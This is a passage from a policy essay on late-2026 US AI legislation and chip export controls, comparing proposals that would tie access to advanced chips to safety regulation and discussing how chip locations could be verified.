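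The lawmakers behind the draft later split it into separate bills so that fewer committees would handle each one. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the Act's duties as varying with the developer's size. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

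In November Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan published a new outline for the bill. It would set a federal minimum and generally leave in force any state law that was at least as protective. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous 36 months would have assessors working on site, with access to internal models and staff. If a developer repeatedly failed to fix a problem, Commerce could order it to act, but would first have to give notice and hold a hearing. Anthropic got neither notice nor a hearing before the June letter. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress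 meets in January has to start again.

If some version passes, Commerce will hold both powers even though no law combines them. CAISI would oversee the assessors while BIS licensed the chips, and the two could share reports without asking California for them. The draft's whistleblower section might also cover both subjects, because it protects employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law "related to the development, deployment, or operation of artificial intelligence". Smuggling chips to a laboratory that trains models arguably fits that description, though a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to include it.

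### The chip bills

Chip legislation was much closer to passing. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The chip bills had not yet become law.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
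|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad, and make chipmakers report suspected diversion | Cleared for the defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, restrict remote access to them, and let Congress review some licences | Cleared for the defence bill, in revised form |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and press allies to do the same | Cleared for the defence bill |
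| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce license remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House; not one of the three |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay people who report illegal chip exports a share of the fines | Passed the Senate and went to the House |

The AI OVERWATCH Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, soon after Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that, in that version, exporters would need a licence for chips above one performance threshold and Commerce could not license chips above another. Commerce would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them by joint resolution. This power is limited because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and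 the president's own administration would be granting the licence. Congress has the same power over arms sales and has never used it to stop one.

A ban written into the law would be harder to avoid. Accounts of the final text differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips, while Eastland writes that the act aims to block chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class for at least 18 months. Both say it covers remote access. Covering remote access could give BIS clearer authority for something like its November rule on rented computing, whose legal basis is uncertain. That would achieve part of what the Remote Access Security Act set out to do.

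The MATCH Act would apply to companies such as Huawei and SMIC as a whole, rather than to individual factories, so that they couldn't buy tools for an old plant and move them to a new one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington applied its own to their companies. Negotiators have softened the bill's original ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so ASML and others could still do this with American permission.

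The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would protect a salesperson who reports a smuggler, which the state disclosure laws don't do. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would shield informants from dismissal and give them 10% to 30% of the fines collected. A $100 million fine could earn an informant up to $30 million, which is probably more than most people in the server trade earn in a career.

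### Chips on condition

None of these bills would make a developer's access to chips depend on how safely it develops AI. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that a government could bar developers from acquiring large numbers of advanced chips unless they accepted safety oversight. The United States would need a new law to do this at home, because export controls don't cover domestic sales. The US government already decides who gets the chips abroad, and its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 showed how it might attach conditions.

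The rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier, the United States and 18 close partners, could buy chips almost without limit. The bottom tier, China and other countries under an arms embargo, would normally get none. Each country in the middle tier had an allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Small orders and approved data centres didn't count against the allowance, and a government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Companies from the top tier that met security conditions could build more in these countries, but they could put no more than 7% of their advanced chips in any one of them.

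With these conditions, BIS tied chip access to security standards that protected chips and model weights from theft and diversion. The conditions didn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or publish the results, so a country with no AI safety law could have qualified.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require such a law. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can obtain civilian nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would set standards for national regulation of frontier AI and certify the countries that met them, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. Belfield would phase this in, starting with a serial number and registry entry for each chip, then adding random audits and security features inside the chips. Access to chips would depend on the safety standards only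 in the last phase. He thinks chips suit this approach better than nuclear goods do, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The coalition of democracies proposed in Amodei's June 2026 essay would also share chips only with countries that met its standards, which go well beyond regulating AI developers. Amodei wants members to coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. He also wants them to reject AI-powered repression, defend one another and help each other through job losses. He doesn't say who would decide whether a country met the standards, or what would happen if it later broke them.

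| | AI Diffusion Rule | Secure Chips Agreement | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | BIS | An international agency | The member governments |
| What it covers | Security of chips and weights, export rules | National regulation of frontier AI | AI safety, export controls, civil liberties, defence and economic policy |
| Who checks | BIS, mainly through companies' reports | The agency | Not specified |
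| Penalty for a breach | Loss of approval, fines or prosecution | Loss of chip imports | Not specified |
| Status | Rescinded in May 2025 before companies had to comply | Academic proposal | Proposal by a company's chief executive |

The Diffusion Rule required the least and came closest to working. An inspector can visit a data centre and see whether it guards its servers, and BIS can hold back a shipment if it doesn't. It is harder to judge whether a country regulates its developers well, and the answer may change after the chips arrive. Only Belfield's design both ties chips to safety regulation and names someone to check it, but it depends on an international agency that doesn't exist. He expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

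Amodei's coalition would be quicker to start, since a few friendly governments could begin without a treaty. But each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so the others would have to either persuade a member that broke the rules to comply or cut it off. The long list of standards makes this harder. A country might regulate AI developers carefully but also use AI to watch its citizens, and the members would have to agree on which mattered more.

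A safety condition also makes little sense for most buyers. A bank with 500 H100s isn't training a frontier model and has nothing to disclose. But Belfield's agreement works country by country, so the bank would lose its chips if its government hadn't passed a law on frontier developers, even if the country has no such developers. A condition on safety testing could instead apply only to sites or companies with the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. A security condition could start much lower, because a few dozen chips are enough to run a stolen model.

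Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute, and he accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods changed this. DeepSeek's low training compute is some sign that better methods are already doing so. Chips would still be a strong incentive for countries that want to train the very best models or serve millions of users, but a weaker one for a country content to be some months behind.

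### What chips can show about themselves

Any of these designs would need a way to track chips after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require one for exported chips, and the House version would also require Commerce to study further safeguards (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server there, and about 26 over optical fibre. A reply to the Singapore server within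 10 milliseconds therefore shows that a chip registered in Malaysia hasn't moved to Shenzhen.

A slow reply shows much less, because a busy network also causes delay. If there is no reply, the chip might be in a smuggler's warehouse, but it could also be broken or in a data centre that keeps its machines offline for security. The check fails completely if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device, which could stay in Malaysia and reply in place of a chip that had left.

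Random inspections could catch some of this. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips at one site and 2% of them are gone. An inspector who looks for 150 chips, chosen at random, will find at least one missing with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

An inspector needs a reliable registry of chips to choose which ones to inspect. Building that registry would be harder than checking it, since Epoch AI could not trace the owners of many existing chips.

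Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. A data centre in Malaysia can pass every location check while renting all its chips to a Chinese company. Belfield describes a method that gives some information about use without revealing the customer's work. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with something the operator hasn't declared. In principle this could expose a large secret training run. It couldn't show whether the model was dangerous, whether the developer had tested it, or whether the developer had been honest in its published safety report, so people would still have to examine the model and the developer.

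Nvidia and other companies used to argue that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them (Eastland). So some tracking is possible now, and operators might be able to install software on chips they already own. But the operator controls the machines that run the software, and a dishonest operator has reason to tamper with it. There is no record yet of how the requirement works against someone trying to cheat. Nvidia also made the announcement three days before its chief executive testified to a Senate committee about export compliance.

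### Would the conditions hold?

Commerce has had trouble enforcing the simpler rules it already has. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, when the affair had become a public scandal. Commerce says it followed proper procedure (Lau and colleagues). A conditional scheme would be much harder to run, because Commerce would have to judge the quality of foreign AI regulation as well as trace chips. The $300 million in the Great American AI Act would help CAISI assess American developers, but the scheme would need similar expertise for every country that applied.

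Money doesn't make up for a lack of political will. According to Lau and colleagues, the administration agreed to H200 sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that by 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. CNAS had calculated that the January rule allowed almost exactly that many. The approved companies included some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. China made no promise about AI safety in return.

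If access to chips is the reward for meeting a safety standard, a president who wants a trade deal can grant it to a country that hasn't met the standard. Congress could prevent this by writing the conditions into law. David Sacks opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act because it would constrain the president, endorsing a post that said it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. He had a point about flexibility, because a conditional scheme needs an official who can approve exports when a country complies. A law could require that official to publish the evidence and wait for Congress to review it, which would at least make it visible when a country was approved without meeting the standard.

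Other governments would also have to believe that the conditions would last. Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. In June 2026 it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models by letter, and in November it added five countries to its licence list with three days' notice. A parliament might need two years to pass a law on frontier AI and set up a regulator, and it has little reason to do so to get chips if Washington might change the conditions before then.

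The United States would also be asking others to do something it hasn't done itself. It has no federal law on frontier AI for Belfield's agency to certify, and the June 2026 order expressly does not authorise the mandatory approvals Amodei thinks are necessary. The European Union would come closer to qualifying. Washington could exempt itself, since it controls the supply, but its partners might then see the standards as a way to restrict competitors. Amodei calls the MATCH Act a good first step towards his coalition, but it could add to that suspicion because it gives allies 150 days to comply, and ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China this year.

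Countries that dislike the conditions could look for another supplier. Opponents of the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have given American buyers priority for chips, argued that overzealous controls could alienate partners and drive them to rivals, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. For now, few chips are available elsewhere, because Huawei can't meet demand even in China. A country that lost access would keep the chips it had but would fall behind quickly. If everyone else doubled their computing power every year, its computing power relative to theirs would fall to half in one year and a quarter in two.

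The threat would matter less to a country that only wants to use AI, because it could run a Chinese open-weight model on a few hundred chips it already owned. A country that hopes to train frontier models needs tens of thousands of new chips every few years, and it can't get them without American permission. Conditions on chips would therefore have the most influence over the few governments and companies whose safety testing matters most, at least until Huawei has chips to spare for export.
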